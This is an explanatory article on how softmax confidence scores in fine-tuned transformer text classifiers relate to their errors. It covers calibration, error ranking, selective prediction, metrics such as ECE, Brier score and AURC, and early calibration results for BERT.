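# Confidence scores and errors in neural text classifiers

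## What a text classifier's confidence score is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, a news story by topic, or a line in an injury report with an occupation code. Classifiers built on neural networks usually also output a number between 0 and 1, called the confidence. One email might be labelled spam with a confidence of 0.97 and another with 0.58. People naturally read the first label as nearly certain and the second as little better than a coin toss. Many organisations act on that reading by accepting labels with high confidence and checking or discarding the others. Whether they are right to do so depends on how confidence relates to the classifier's mistakes.

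Much of the research on this question concerns fine-tuned transformers. A transformer is a neural network that computes a representation of each word in a text using the words around it. Developers first train a large one on unlabelled text (pretraining), then train it further on a smaller collection of texts that people have labelled for a specific task (fine-tuning). Google's BERT is the standard example. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained the model on English Wikipedia and a large corpus of books. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals.

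### From a text to a label

The online course from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, includes a worked example called *Behind the pipeline*. It follows the sentence "I hate this so much!" through a small relative of BERT, fine-tuned to classify short texts as positive or negative.

A tokeniser first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then replaces each token with an integer from a fixed vocabulary, which in BERT has about 30,000 entries. "Hate", for example, becomes 5223. The whole sentence becomes eight integers: five for the words, one for the exclamation mark, and two for special markers that the tokeniser adds at the beginning and end.

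The encoder, a stack of transformer layers, then turns each integer into a vector of 768 numbers. At every layer, each vector takes in information from the others, to its left and right, so the vector for "this" comes to depend on "hate". After fine-tuning, the vector at the opening marker serves as a summary of the whole text. Devlin and colleagues warn that without fine-tuning, this vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence.

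The classification layer then multiplies the summary vector by a set of weights to produce one number per label, called a logit. In BERT, this layer is the only part that fine-tuning adds. Three labels need 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights, compared with the 110 million parameters already in the smaller version of BERT. Fine-tuning adjusts both the new weights and the existing parameters. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. In the Hugging Face example, they are 4.17 for the negative label and −3.35 for the positive label.

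A function called softmax converts the logits to probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides each result by the total, which makes them add up to 1. For K labels with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of label k is

exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The "hated" example gets a probability of 0.9995 for negative and 0.0005 for positive. The model predicts the label with the highest probability, here negative, and that probability is the softmax confidence. It is also called the maximum softmax probability, MaxProb, or softmax response, the name Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) gave it in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. The calculation doesn't use any record of how often the model has been right on similar texts. It only transforms two logits into 0.9995, so any agreement with the model's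 actual accuracy has to come from training or a later correction.

### What softmax does to the logits

A news classifier with three labels might produce logits of 3, 1 and 0 for a story. The table shows the softmax calculation for these logits, then for the same logits divided by 2.

| Label | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logit ÷ 2 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
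| Business | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Politics | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.14 |

Dividing the logits by the temperature lowers the confidence from 0.84 to 0.63, but the predicted label is still sport. Temperature scaling means choosing the temperature on held-out labelled texts so that the probabilities fit the true labels as well as possible. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that it is surprisingly effective at correcting overconfident networks. A very high temperature pushes every probability towards 1/K, and a temperature near zero pushes the top one towards 1. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the labels within a text, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. They also warn that if the held-out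 set contains no errors, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which gives every prediction a confidence of 1.

Softmax scores crowd together near 1 because the exponential grows fast, which matters to anyone who reads them as degrees of certainty. One of Hugging Face's two example sentences, a cheerful one about waiting for a course, has a gap of 3.2 between its two logits and a confidence of 0.96. The other, "I hate this so much!", has a gap of 7.5, but its confidence is only 0.04 higher.

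Softmax also has to divide all the probability among the available labels, leaving none for "none of these". Only the differences between logits count, so logits of 103, 101 and 100 would give the news story the same 0.84 as 3, 1 and 0. If the news classifier is given a recipe, it still labels it sport, business or politics, with probabilities that add up to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, ran a similar test on a simple classifier, much smaller than BERT. They trained it on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, then gave it posts from the other five. Its mean confidence on those posts, for which no available label could be right, was 65%, compared with 53% on the posts it misclassified from the familiar topics.

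### What training rewards

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For a single text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label in the training data. If the annotators marked the story above as sport, its loss is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17. If they marked it as politics, the loss is about 3.17. Training therefore moves probability from the other labels to the given label, even if the annotators chose badly.

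It is reasonable to hope that this produces meaningful probabilities because, as Guo and colleagues note, the expected loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true ones: if 70% of texts of some kind are about sport, the best output for such a text is 0.7. But the expected loss is an average over all possible texts, and a network trains on a finite sample that it can often fit almost perfectly. Once it labels nearly every training text correctly, the loss can still fall if the logits grow. Doubling logits of 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0 changes no label, but it raises the top probability from 0.84 to 0.98 and cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020), a study of BERT and its successor RoBERTa, also describes how standard training concentrates probability on the given label. How much harm this does in practice differs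 between models and between kinds of text.

### Two questions about one number

People who ask whether confidence scores are "reliable" may be asking either of two things.

Confidence scores can be judged on calibration and error ranking. Calibration is how closely the scores match observed accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated and 100 of its predictions each have a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. Error ranking is whether wrong predictions get lower scores than right ones, regardless of the scores' actual values.

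A classifier's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking its predictions, or the reverse. Suppose a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its scores can't help find the errors because every prediction has the same score. Now suppose another classifier gives 0.99 to all its correct predictions and 0.98 to all its wrong ones, and is right 80% of the time. These scores are much too high as probabilities, but they rank the predictions perfectly, so a cutoff between 0.98 and 0.99 removes every error and no correct predictions.

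Hendrycks and Gimpel reported evidence on both questions from the same experiments. Their classifier for IMDB film reviews, again a simple one, was wrong on 11.9% of the test reviews, and its mean confidence on those errors was 74%. They took figures like this as a sign that the softmax probability is misleading when viewed in isolation. The 74% is weaker evidence than it seems, because confidence cannot fall below 50% with two labels, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on one in five of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. If such a classifier's scores were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, its mean confidence on errors would be 67%. Their result on ranking is easier to interpret. A randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for an uninformative score.

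Whether calibration or error ranking matters more depends on how someone uses the score. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention offers a tool that assigns industry and occupation codes to job records. *About Output*, a guide to the tool's output files, describes the probability given with each code as its "expected accuracy". A user who interprets the probability that way needs it to be calibrated. Someone who only wants to check the most doubtful tenth of the codes by hand needs good error ranking and can ignore the scale. Geifman and El-Yaniv defended softmax confidence on similar grounds. Critics had objected to treating it as a probability, but a coherent ranking is enough for rejecting doubtful cases.

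### Accepting some predictions and declining others

Selective prediction means accepting the predictions whose scores reach a threshold and abstaining on the rest. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as an ordinary classifier paired with a function that gives each input a score. The function can be softmax confidence or any other score that ranks inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. If 700 out of 1,000 texts pass a threshold of 0.9 and the classifier mislabels 21 of them, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 3%. Those 21 are confident errors, which are wrong predictions whose scores reach the threshold in use.

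Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It should also lower the selective risk, to the extent that errors rank near the bottom by confidence. With a perfect ranking, a classifier that is right on 80% of texts could cover 80% of them without error. Real scores rank texts imperfectly but can still be very useful. Geifman and El-Yaniv took an image classifier with an error rate of about 6.5% and used softmax confidence to accept 79% of the test images. The error rate on the accepted images was 0.9%.

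*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats the two usual ways to pick the threshold as separate problems. An organisation can set a maximum error rate and look for the most coverage within that limit, or it can set the coverage, perhaps because it has staff to check only a fifth of the cases, and look for the lowest error rate. Either way, it needs a sample of texts with known labels to measure the coverage and error rate at a given threshold. Without one, an organisation that picks a threshold of 0.95 because it expects at most 5% of the accepted labels to be wrong is relying entirely on the scores being calibrated.

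The choice of threshold also depends on which mistakes people mind most. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg's announcement in January 2025 that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". With the same classifier, a higher threshold means fewer wrongful removals but leaves more violating posts up.

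Coverage in working systems can vary widely. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a model to code written accounts of workplace injuries and assigns the model's codes automatically when its confidence exceeds a set threshold. The bureau has used a transformer since survey year 2021. It reports that its earlier models automatically assigned 26% of occupation codes in 2014, 90% in 2019 and 65% in 2020.

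The most direct use of the score is to accept high-confidence labels automatically and send the remaining cases to a person or another system. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes one model that predicts whether a post breaks a rule and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers, whose decisions can help train the technology. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, adds that a low score can also trigger the collection of more data or a call to a more expensive model. In active learning, developers with a limited annotation budget pay people to label the texts on which the current model has the lowest confidence. In self-training, developers treat the model's high-confidence labels on unlabelled texts as correct and add them to the training data, including any that are wrong. Researchers who use a classifier to estimate,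 for example, what share of a million posts complain about a hospital sometimes drop the low-confidence posts first, which can bias the result if those posts differ from the ones they keep.

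## How to measure whether confidence tracks errors

Every common measure needs a set of test texts with known labels. The classifier labels each text, and the evaluator records the confidence c and a number z, which is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Ten predictions, sorted by confidence, are enough to show how the measures work.

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
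|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

This classifier is right on seven of the ten texts, but its mean confidence is 0.84.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A single prediction is either right or wrong, so nobody can check a confidence of 0.84 against one text. A reliability diagram therefore groups predictions into confidence bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. It plots each bin as a point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated classifier has all its points on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. In the example, the five predictions above 0.9 have a mean confidence of 0.962 and an accuracy of 0.8, so their point is below the diagonal.

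The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number: the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. If bin b holds n_b of the N predictions, then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

With bins of width 0.1, the top bin contributes 5/10 × 0.162 = 0.081, and all the bins together give an ECE of 0.280.

That figure depends heavily on the bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the original definition of ECE did not specify how to form them or handle more than two labels. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width and looked only at the predicted label, as many researchers have since. With four equal bins instead of ten, the ECE of the same ten predictions drops from 0.280 to 0.144. The wider bins mix right predictions, whose confidence was below 1, with wrong ones, whose confidence was above 0, so the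 differences between confidence and correctness partly cancel.

*CATfOOD* (2023), a study of training models on counterfactual examples, gives this cancellation as one reason for using a different measure. For example, the bin from 0.9 to 1 might hold 50 predictions scored 0.91, all correct, and 50 scored 0.99, of which 45 are correct. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so it adds nothing to the ECE, even though the predictions with higher scores are less accurate.

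Narrower bins reduce the cancellation but add noise. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 25 texts a confidence of 0.8, it will often get 18 or 22 of them right instead of 20, and either result adds to the ECE. The average gap between confidence and accuracy in such a bin is about 0.06, and it is still about 0.03 with 100 texts. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) analyses this bias and identifies estimators that suffer less from it. ECEs of 0.02 and 0.03 from two papers are therefore weak evidence of which classifier is better calibrated, unless the bins and test set sizes are similar.

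The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − z_i)².

A correct prediction at 0.99 adds 0.0001 to the sum, while a wrong one at 0.97 adds 0.94. The ten predictions have a Brier score of 0.201, and the three errors account for 91% of it. This version uses only the confidence in the predicted label. A fuller version compares each label's probability with 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't, then averages over the labels. The two versions give the same result when there are two labels.

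### Comparing right predictions with wrong ones

The error-detection AUROC measures ranking alone. It considers every possible pair of one right and one wrong prediction, and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

Seven right and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs. Fifteen are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.71. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of right predictions accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted as the threshold falls. This area equals the share of correctly ordered pairs. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) prove in *Beyond ECE* that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves this kind of AUC the same. Squaring all ten confidences, for example, changes the ECE but leaves the AUROC at 0.71.

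Selective risk, the error rate among the predictions accepted at a threshold, is closer to what an organisation experiences. At a threshold of 0.8, the example has a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 1 in 7, or 14%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers coverage to 50% and raises selective risk to 20%, because it removes two correct predictions but keeps the error with a confidence of 0.97.

*When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) has a larger example, a RoBERTa classifier that sorts social media texts into three sentiments. Its accuracy was 82.2% on all predictions and 88.9% on the 4,300 that remained after a confidence threshold of 0.6 withheld 14% of them. Only 41.3% of the withheld predictions were right, so the threshold did find a weak group. But by these percentages it caught about 410 of roughly 890 errors, and the rest, more than half, had a confidence of at least 0.6.

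A risk-coverage curve shows selective risk at every coverage, starting with only the most confident prediction and ending with all of them. The area under it, AURC, is the average height of the curve:

AURC = (1/N) Σ_k (errors among the k most confident predictions) / k, for k from 1 to N.

The AURC for the ten predictions is 0.187, and lower is better. The error at 0.97 confidence alone accounts for 77% of the area. It is the third prediction accepted and stays in the accepted set at every higher coverage, whereas the error at 0.55 counts only when the classifier accepts all ten predictions. AURC is therefore very sensitive to errors near the top of the ranking, including at low coverages that an organisation may never use.

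It also depends on accuracy. Take a classifier that is wrong on 2% of texts and has random confidence scores. Its expected AURC is 0.020. A classifier that is wrong on 20% of texts but ranks every error below every right prediction has an AURC of about 0.021, which is slightly worse. To separate ranking from accuracy, evaluators compare the curve with that of an oracle that accepts every correct prediction first. The oracle's selective risk stays at zero until the right predictions run out, then climbs to the overall error rate r. On a large test set, the area under its curve is

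oracle AURC = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The excess AURC is the classifier's AURC minus the oracle's. For the ten predictions, the exact value is 0.187 − 0.065 = 0.122. The classifier with perfect ranking and 20% errors has an excess of zero, and the one with random scores and 2% errors has an excess of 0.020. The excess still isn't comparable across very different error rates. Random scores give an excess of 0.18 when 20% of predictions are wrong, so an excess of 0.02 can mean useless ranking in an accurate classifier but very good ranking in a weak one. Rabanser and Papernot also break down the gap to the oracle by cause.

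### Where the measures disagree

Three hypothetical classifiers show how much the measures can differ. The first gives all 100 of its predictions a confidence of 0.9, and 90 are correct. The second also gets 90 of 100 right, but gives its correct predictions a confidence of 0.99 and its errors 0.95. The third gives all 1,000 of its predictions a confidence of 0.98, and 970 are correct. The ECEs use bins of width 0.1.

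| Measure | All 0.9, 90% right | Right 0.99, wrong 0.95 | All 0.98, 97% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.086 | 0.010 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AURC | 0.100 | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| Excess AURC | 0.094 | 0 | 0.030 |

Anyone choosing a classifier by expected calibration error (ECE) would pick the one that gives every input a score of 0.9, but only the classifier with the worst ECE produces scores that can be used to find errors.

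These two classifiers have nearly the same Brier score, but recalibration would help only one of them. The classifier that scores every prediction 0.9 is already well calibrated, and its scores can't separate errors from correct predictions. The other classifier gives errors 0.95 and correct predictions 0.99, so mapping 0.95 to 0 and 0.99 to 1 would reduce its Brier score to zero.

Real scores are rarely so extreme, but the conflict also occurs in practice. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) tested more than ten ways of estimating confidence on 347,496 answers from six models that reason step by step. Its main finding was a persistent trade-off between AUROC and ECE. These models write out solutions instead of choosing from fixed labels, so the trade-off may differ in size for text classifiers.

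### How high accuracy hides confident errors

The classifier that scores everything 0.98 has an ECE of only 0.01, yet its 30 errors have an average confidence of 0.98. The ECE mostly reflects the correct predictions, which outnumber the errors by 32 to 1. If accuracy fell to 90% and the scores stayed the same, the ECE would rise to 0.08 and the Brier score from 0.029 to 0.096 because there would be more errors, even though their average confidence would still be 0.98.

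Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work out the general relation. If every prediction has confidence q and a share a of them is right, then

ECE = |a − q| and Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q).

The Brier score falls as accuracy rises whenever q is above 0.5. The ECE also falls, as long as the classifier is overconfident. More realistic scores behave similarly. Suppose two classifiers both average 0.98 confidence on their right predictions and 0.90 on their wrong ones, and both are overconfident in every bin. If one is 85% accurate and the other 95%, their ECEs are 0.118 and 0.026.

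Yang and colleagues also looked for the effect in large language models answering questions. They made 40 comparisons, each between a stronger and a weaker model or between more and less reasoning by the same model. The correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.67, so larger accuracy advantages tended to come with larger apparent calibration advantages.

For text classification, the most direct evidence comes from *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration* (Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues, 2026), which compared small and large language models, fine-tuned as classifiers, with logistic regression. Logistic regression is an older method that, for text, usually gives each word a weight and turns the weighted sum into probabilities. It served as the reference because it is known to be well calibrated. The language models classified more accurately but remained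 markedly overconfident. This overconfidence was only partly visible in the ECE and the Brier score, and by these measures the language models sometimes even appeared better calibrated than logistic regression.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the result to the large share of correct predictions. When a classifier is nearly always right, a confidence close to 1 is nearly always close to the outcome, and the few confident errors barely change the average. They propose the Balanced Brier Score, which balances the contributions of right and wrong predictions within each confidence bin. On this score, both the small and the large transformers look substantially worse calibrated, which agrees with the calibration curves.

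*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) uses the name "balanced Brier score" for a different measure, which gives equal weight to the two true classes, whether or not the model's predictions were correct.

### What balancing gives up

A simpler balanced score, without bins, shows the effect of the reweighting. It averages the squared differences separately over the right and wrong predictions, then takes the mean of the two averages. For the classifier that scores everything 0.98, this gives (0.0004 + 0.9604) / 2 = 0.48, whether its accuracy is 97% or 90%, and nearly all of that comes from the confident errors.

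The price is that the score is no longer proper. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The ordinary Brier score has this property. If a prediction has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest when c equals p. Balancing divides the part for right predictions by the overall accuracy a and the part for wrong ones by 1 − a (both parts are also halved, which makes no difference here). The best confidence then satisfies

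c / (1 − c) = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − a) / a].

When overall accuracy is 97%, a prediction whose true chance of being right is 97% gets its best expected balanced score at a confidence of 0.5. A prediction with a 99% chance gets its best at 0.75. A classifier that assigns every prediction a confidence of 0.97, matching its accuracy, gets a balanced score of 0.47. Assigning 0.5 to every prediction would improve the score to 0.25.

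Balancing within each bin has the same problem if right and wrong predictions get equal total weight. For predictions that share a confidence c, the balanced score is ((1 − c)² + c²) / 2, which is lowest at c = 0.5 regardless of the bin's accuracy.

In comparisons with logistic regression, a gap on a balanced score can't establish by itself that the more accurate model is miscalibrated. For example, a classifier that scores everything 0.97 and is right 97% of the time has a simple balanced score of 0.47, while one that scores everything 0.85 and is right 85% of the time has a score of 0.37. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the less accurate one looks better calibrated. In the study by Fonseca and colleagues, the calibration curves are the better evidence of overconfidence, and the Balanced Brier Score mainly shows how high the confidence scores are on errors.

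MacroCE, an earlier balanced measure, has a similar weakness. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Re-Examining Calibration*, arguing that conventional evaluation can encourage a system to give every prediction the same mediocre confidence. MacroCE averages 1 − c over the right predictions and c over the wrong ones, where c is the confidence, then takes the mean of the two averages. None of the usual calibration methods significantly improved the MacroCE of a system that finds and extracts answers to questions. However, the best strategy under MacroCE is to give a confidence of 1 to every prediction with an above-average chance of being right and 0 to every other. This separates the two groups as widely as possible, but the numbers no longer have any meaning as probabilities.

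Yang and colleagues use a more moderate method to compare two models. They give more weight to the more accurate model's errors, and less to its correct answers, until its weighted accuracy matches the other's. In comparisons of small and large models, this reversed which one was better calibrated in up to 53% of cases, depending on the measure and on how they obtained the confidence. But reweighting can also make a perfectly calibrated classifier appear miscalibrated. The perfectly calibrated classifier that scores everything 0.97 would have an ECE of 0.07 after reweighting to 90% accuracy.

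It is possible to emphasise confident errors without penalising good calibration. Martin-Maroto and colleagues start from the fact that ECE counts a gap of 0.05 the same way everywhere. At a confidence of 0.55 that gap means 50% errors instead of the promised 45%. At 0.95 it means twice as many errors as promised. Their Calibrated Size Ratio adds up 1 / (1 − c) over the errors and divides by the number of predictions:

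Calibrated Size Ratio = (1/N) Σ_errors 1 / (1 − c_i).

A calibrated classifier gets a ratio of about 1. The classifier that scores all 1,000 predictions 0.98 gets 1.5, because it makes 30 errors where its scores imply 20. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily high while the ECE stays below 1/N. The ratio's sensitivity is also a weakness, because among 1,000 predictions, a single error at a confidence of 0.9999 adds 10 to the ratio, and that "error" may be a mistake by the person who labelled the test text.

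### The case for proper scoring rules

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that calibration metrics should play no role in judging how good a classifier's probabilities are, and that evaluators should use proper scoring rules such as the Brier score or the cross-entropy instead. Their standard example is a classifier that ignores the text and always outputs the overall frequency of each label. It is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs carry no information about any particular text. Reporting accuracy alongside the ECE doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves no way to choose between two classifiers when one has the better accuracy and the other the better ECE.

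The argument for proper scoring rules is that they measure how well confidence scores support decisions. Suppose that accepting a wrong label costs ten times as much as checking a label by hand. A user who trusts the confidence c accepts a label when the expected cost of an error, 10 × (1 − c), is less than 1, or when c is above 0.9. The actual cost of those decisions on test texts measures how good the probabilities were for that purpose. Ferrer and Ramos explain how averaging such costs over many cost ratios produces the cross-entropy or, with less weight on extreme ratios, the Brier score, so a better score means better decisions on average across those ratios.

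One recommendation is to divide the Brier score by that of a classifier that always outputs the label frequencies. A result above 1 means the probabilities are worse than ignoring the text. The division helps because a Brier score of 0.05 could be impressive on a balanced task but poor on one where 97% of texts have the same label.

Ferrer and Ramos still see a use for measuring calibration during development. A developer can fit a recalibration step on held-out data and measure how much the proper score improves. They call this improvement calibration loss, and what remains after recalibration reflects how well the outputs distinguish the labels. They prefer this measure to ECE because ECE in effect fits a crude recalibration, one value per bin, to the test data itself. As a result, ECE overstates miscalibration when the bins hold few texts and can understate it when the bins fit the scores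 poorly. With more than two labels, it also ignores every probability except the highest.

On this view, it is fine for the Brier score to improve with accuracy, because a more accurate classifier supports better decisions. Fonseca and colleagues' complaint applies when people read the Brier score as a measure of calibration, as they often do.

Ferrer and Ramos go too far, however, when they conclude that reporting calibration has no practical role if nobody can change the system. Someone who uses a finished tool and reads its probabilities as expected accuracy, as the CDC's guide suggests for its occupation codes, needs to know whether predictions scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time. The Brier score doesn't show this, since it was 0.090 both for the classifier that was right exactly 90% of the time when it reported 0.9 and for the one that was always wrong when it reported 0.95.

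### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what someone intends to do with the scores.

| Practical question | Suitable measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does 0.9 mean a 90% chance of being right? | Reliability diagram; ECE with its bins stated | A low ECE can coexist with useless ranking |
| Do this classifier's errors sit near the bottom of its ranking? | Error-detection AUROC | Takes no account of how many errors there are |
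| How many errors remain if the classifier handles 80% of cases? | Selective risk at 80% coverage | Covers one operating point only |
| Which classifier leaves fewer errors across all coverages? | AURC | Mixes accuracy with ranking |
| How far is the ranking from perfect? | Excess AURC | Its scale changes with the error rate |
| Which probabilities support better decisions overall? | Normalised Brier score or cross-entropy | Doesn't separate calibration from ranking |
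| How confident are the errors? | Mean confidence on errors; a balanced score | Can make a calibrated, accurate classifier look bad |

AUROC needs care when the classifiers being compared have different accuracies. A classifier that is right on 95% of texts has a selective risk of 5% without declining any. One that is right on 80% would have to decline about 16% of the texts to match it, even with an AUROC of 1. Selective risk at the intended coverage is more useful than AUROC for choosing between them.

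No single measure answers all of these questions, so it makes sense to report several. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) does this for 15 annotation tasks. It gives the ECE with 15 bins, the Brier score, the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage (which is 1 minus AURC), and the accuracy and coverage at a threshold of 0.9. It also shows why a report should include the number of scored cases. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the language models tested, gave no confidence estimate for 55% of items. The study counted those items towards accuracy but left them out of the calibration figures, so the calibration figures describe less than half of that model's answers.

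Every measure of ranking is also less precise when the test set contains few errors, as it often does when the classifier is accurate. With 30 errors among 1,000 predictions, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.06, so another confidence score with an AUROC of 0.83 on a similar test set may be no better.

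## How well calibrated fine-tuned transformers are

Ordinary fine-tuned transformers have had expected calibration errors (ECE) from under 2% to over 13% on texts like those in their training data. They nearly always err by being overconfident. BERT alone has had ECEs of 2.5% and 11.6%, so the architecture can't be the main explanation for this range. The training method matters more, because of the loss it minimises.

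### How training produces overconfidence

Suppose a two-label classifier is right on all its training texts and on 90% of new ones. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the winning logit beats the other by the same gap on every text. Training can widen this gap without changing any predicted label.

| Gap between logits | Confidence | Loss on training texts | Accuracy on new texts | Loss on new texts |
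|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 90% | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 90% | 0.418 |
| 6.0 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 90% | 0.602 |

Widening the gap between the logits keeps lowering the training loss, as doubling the logits did for the news story. At confidence p, a slight widening cuts that loss by (1 − p) times the increase in the gap. On new texts, a wider gap also increases the loss on every error, so the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where confidence equals accuracy, and rises beyond that. The training loss does not show this rise because the classifier makes no errors on the training texts.

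This account goes back to Guo and colleagues, who observed the pattern in a 110-layer image classifier. When they lowered the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the test loss and error rate both dropped immediately. The test loss then rose again while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Choosing the version with the best accuracy therefore tends to mean choosing an overconfident one.

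They also found that deeper and wider networks had higher ECEs, and that stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept lowering the ECE even after it stopped improving accuracy. They did not claim that these relationships were causal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a 2026 guide to fast classifiers, cites them as showing that transformers are overconfident too, but they did not test any transformers.

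Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on small samples of three text collections. The test loss fell and then rose, even though they used weight decay. The weights near the output also grew larger than in models trained with a penalty on confidence. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, trained RoBERTa on pairs of questions for three epochs and found that its average confidence kept rising on familiar pairs, pairs of tweets and Wikipedia passages. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models that generate text also raised the confidence of most outputs from epoch to epoch, whether or not the outputs improved.

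### The first measurements on BERT

In 2020, Desai and Durrett tested whether BERT is poorly calibrated, as we would expect of such a large model if larger networks are worse calibrated. They used three tasks, each with one test set from the same source as the training data and one from a different source.

- **Inference:** decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The models trained on a collection called SNLI, and the shifted set was MNLI, which covers more genres.
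- **Paraphrase:** decide whether two questions from the website Quora (QQP) mean the same. The shifted set, TwitterPPDB, has pairs of tweets.
- **Common sense:** pick the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence (SWAG). The shifted set, HellaSWAG, is deliberately hard for pretrained models.

They fine-tuned for at most three epochs, averaged five runs and used ten bins for the ECE. The table gives their results for BERT. The last column is the temperature that best suited each dataset.

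| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE with label smoothing | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.0% | 2.5% | 1.1% | 7.1% | 1.20 |
| QQP | 90.3% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 6.3% | 1.34 |
| SWAG | 79.4% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 10.0% | 0.99 |
| MNLI (shifted) | 73.5% | 7.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.41 |
| TwitterPPDB (shifted) | 87.6% | 8.5% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 2.91 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 34.5% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 5.7% | 3.61 |

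Desai and Durrett concluded that pretrained models are calibrated without any correction on text similar to their training data. On such text, RoBERTa was slightly better calibrated than BERT, with ECEs between 1.8% and 2.3%. They also trained two much smaller networks without pretraining. These had lower ECEs than BERT on SNLI, 1.0% and 1.3%, but reached 40.4% and 19.6% on HellaSWAG. Larger size did not worsen calibration as it had in the image networks, perhaps because pretraining compensated for it.

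BERT had learned little that carried over to HellaSWAG, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, and its average confidence there was at most 47%. The HellaSWAG results also depend heavily on the sample. Desai and Durrett split each development set in half and tested on one half. On the other half of HellaSWAG, BERT's ECE was only 2.2%, and RoBERTa was right on 59% of the items instead of 42%. Each half has about 5,000 items, so chance can't explain a difference that large, and the halves must have held different kinds of material.

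Temperature scaling worked on the shifted sets only to the extent that they needed the same correction as the familiar ones. Desai and Durrett fitted the temperature on familiar text. SNLI needed 1.20 and MNLI 1.41, so the correction carried over fairly well and halved the ECE. SWAG needed 0.99, which is almost no correction, while HellaSWAG needed 3.61. (A temperature of 0.99 can't explain the improvement on SWAG itself. Probably the five runs needed different temperatures that averaged out near 1.)

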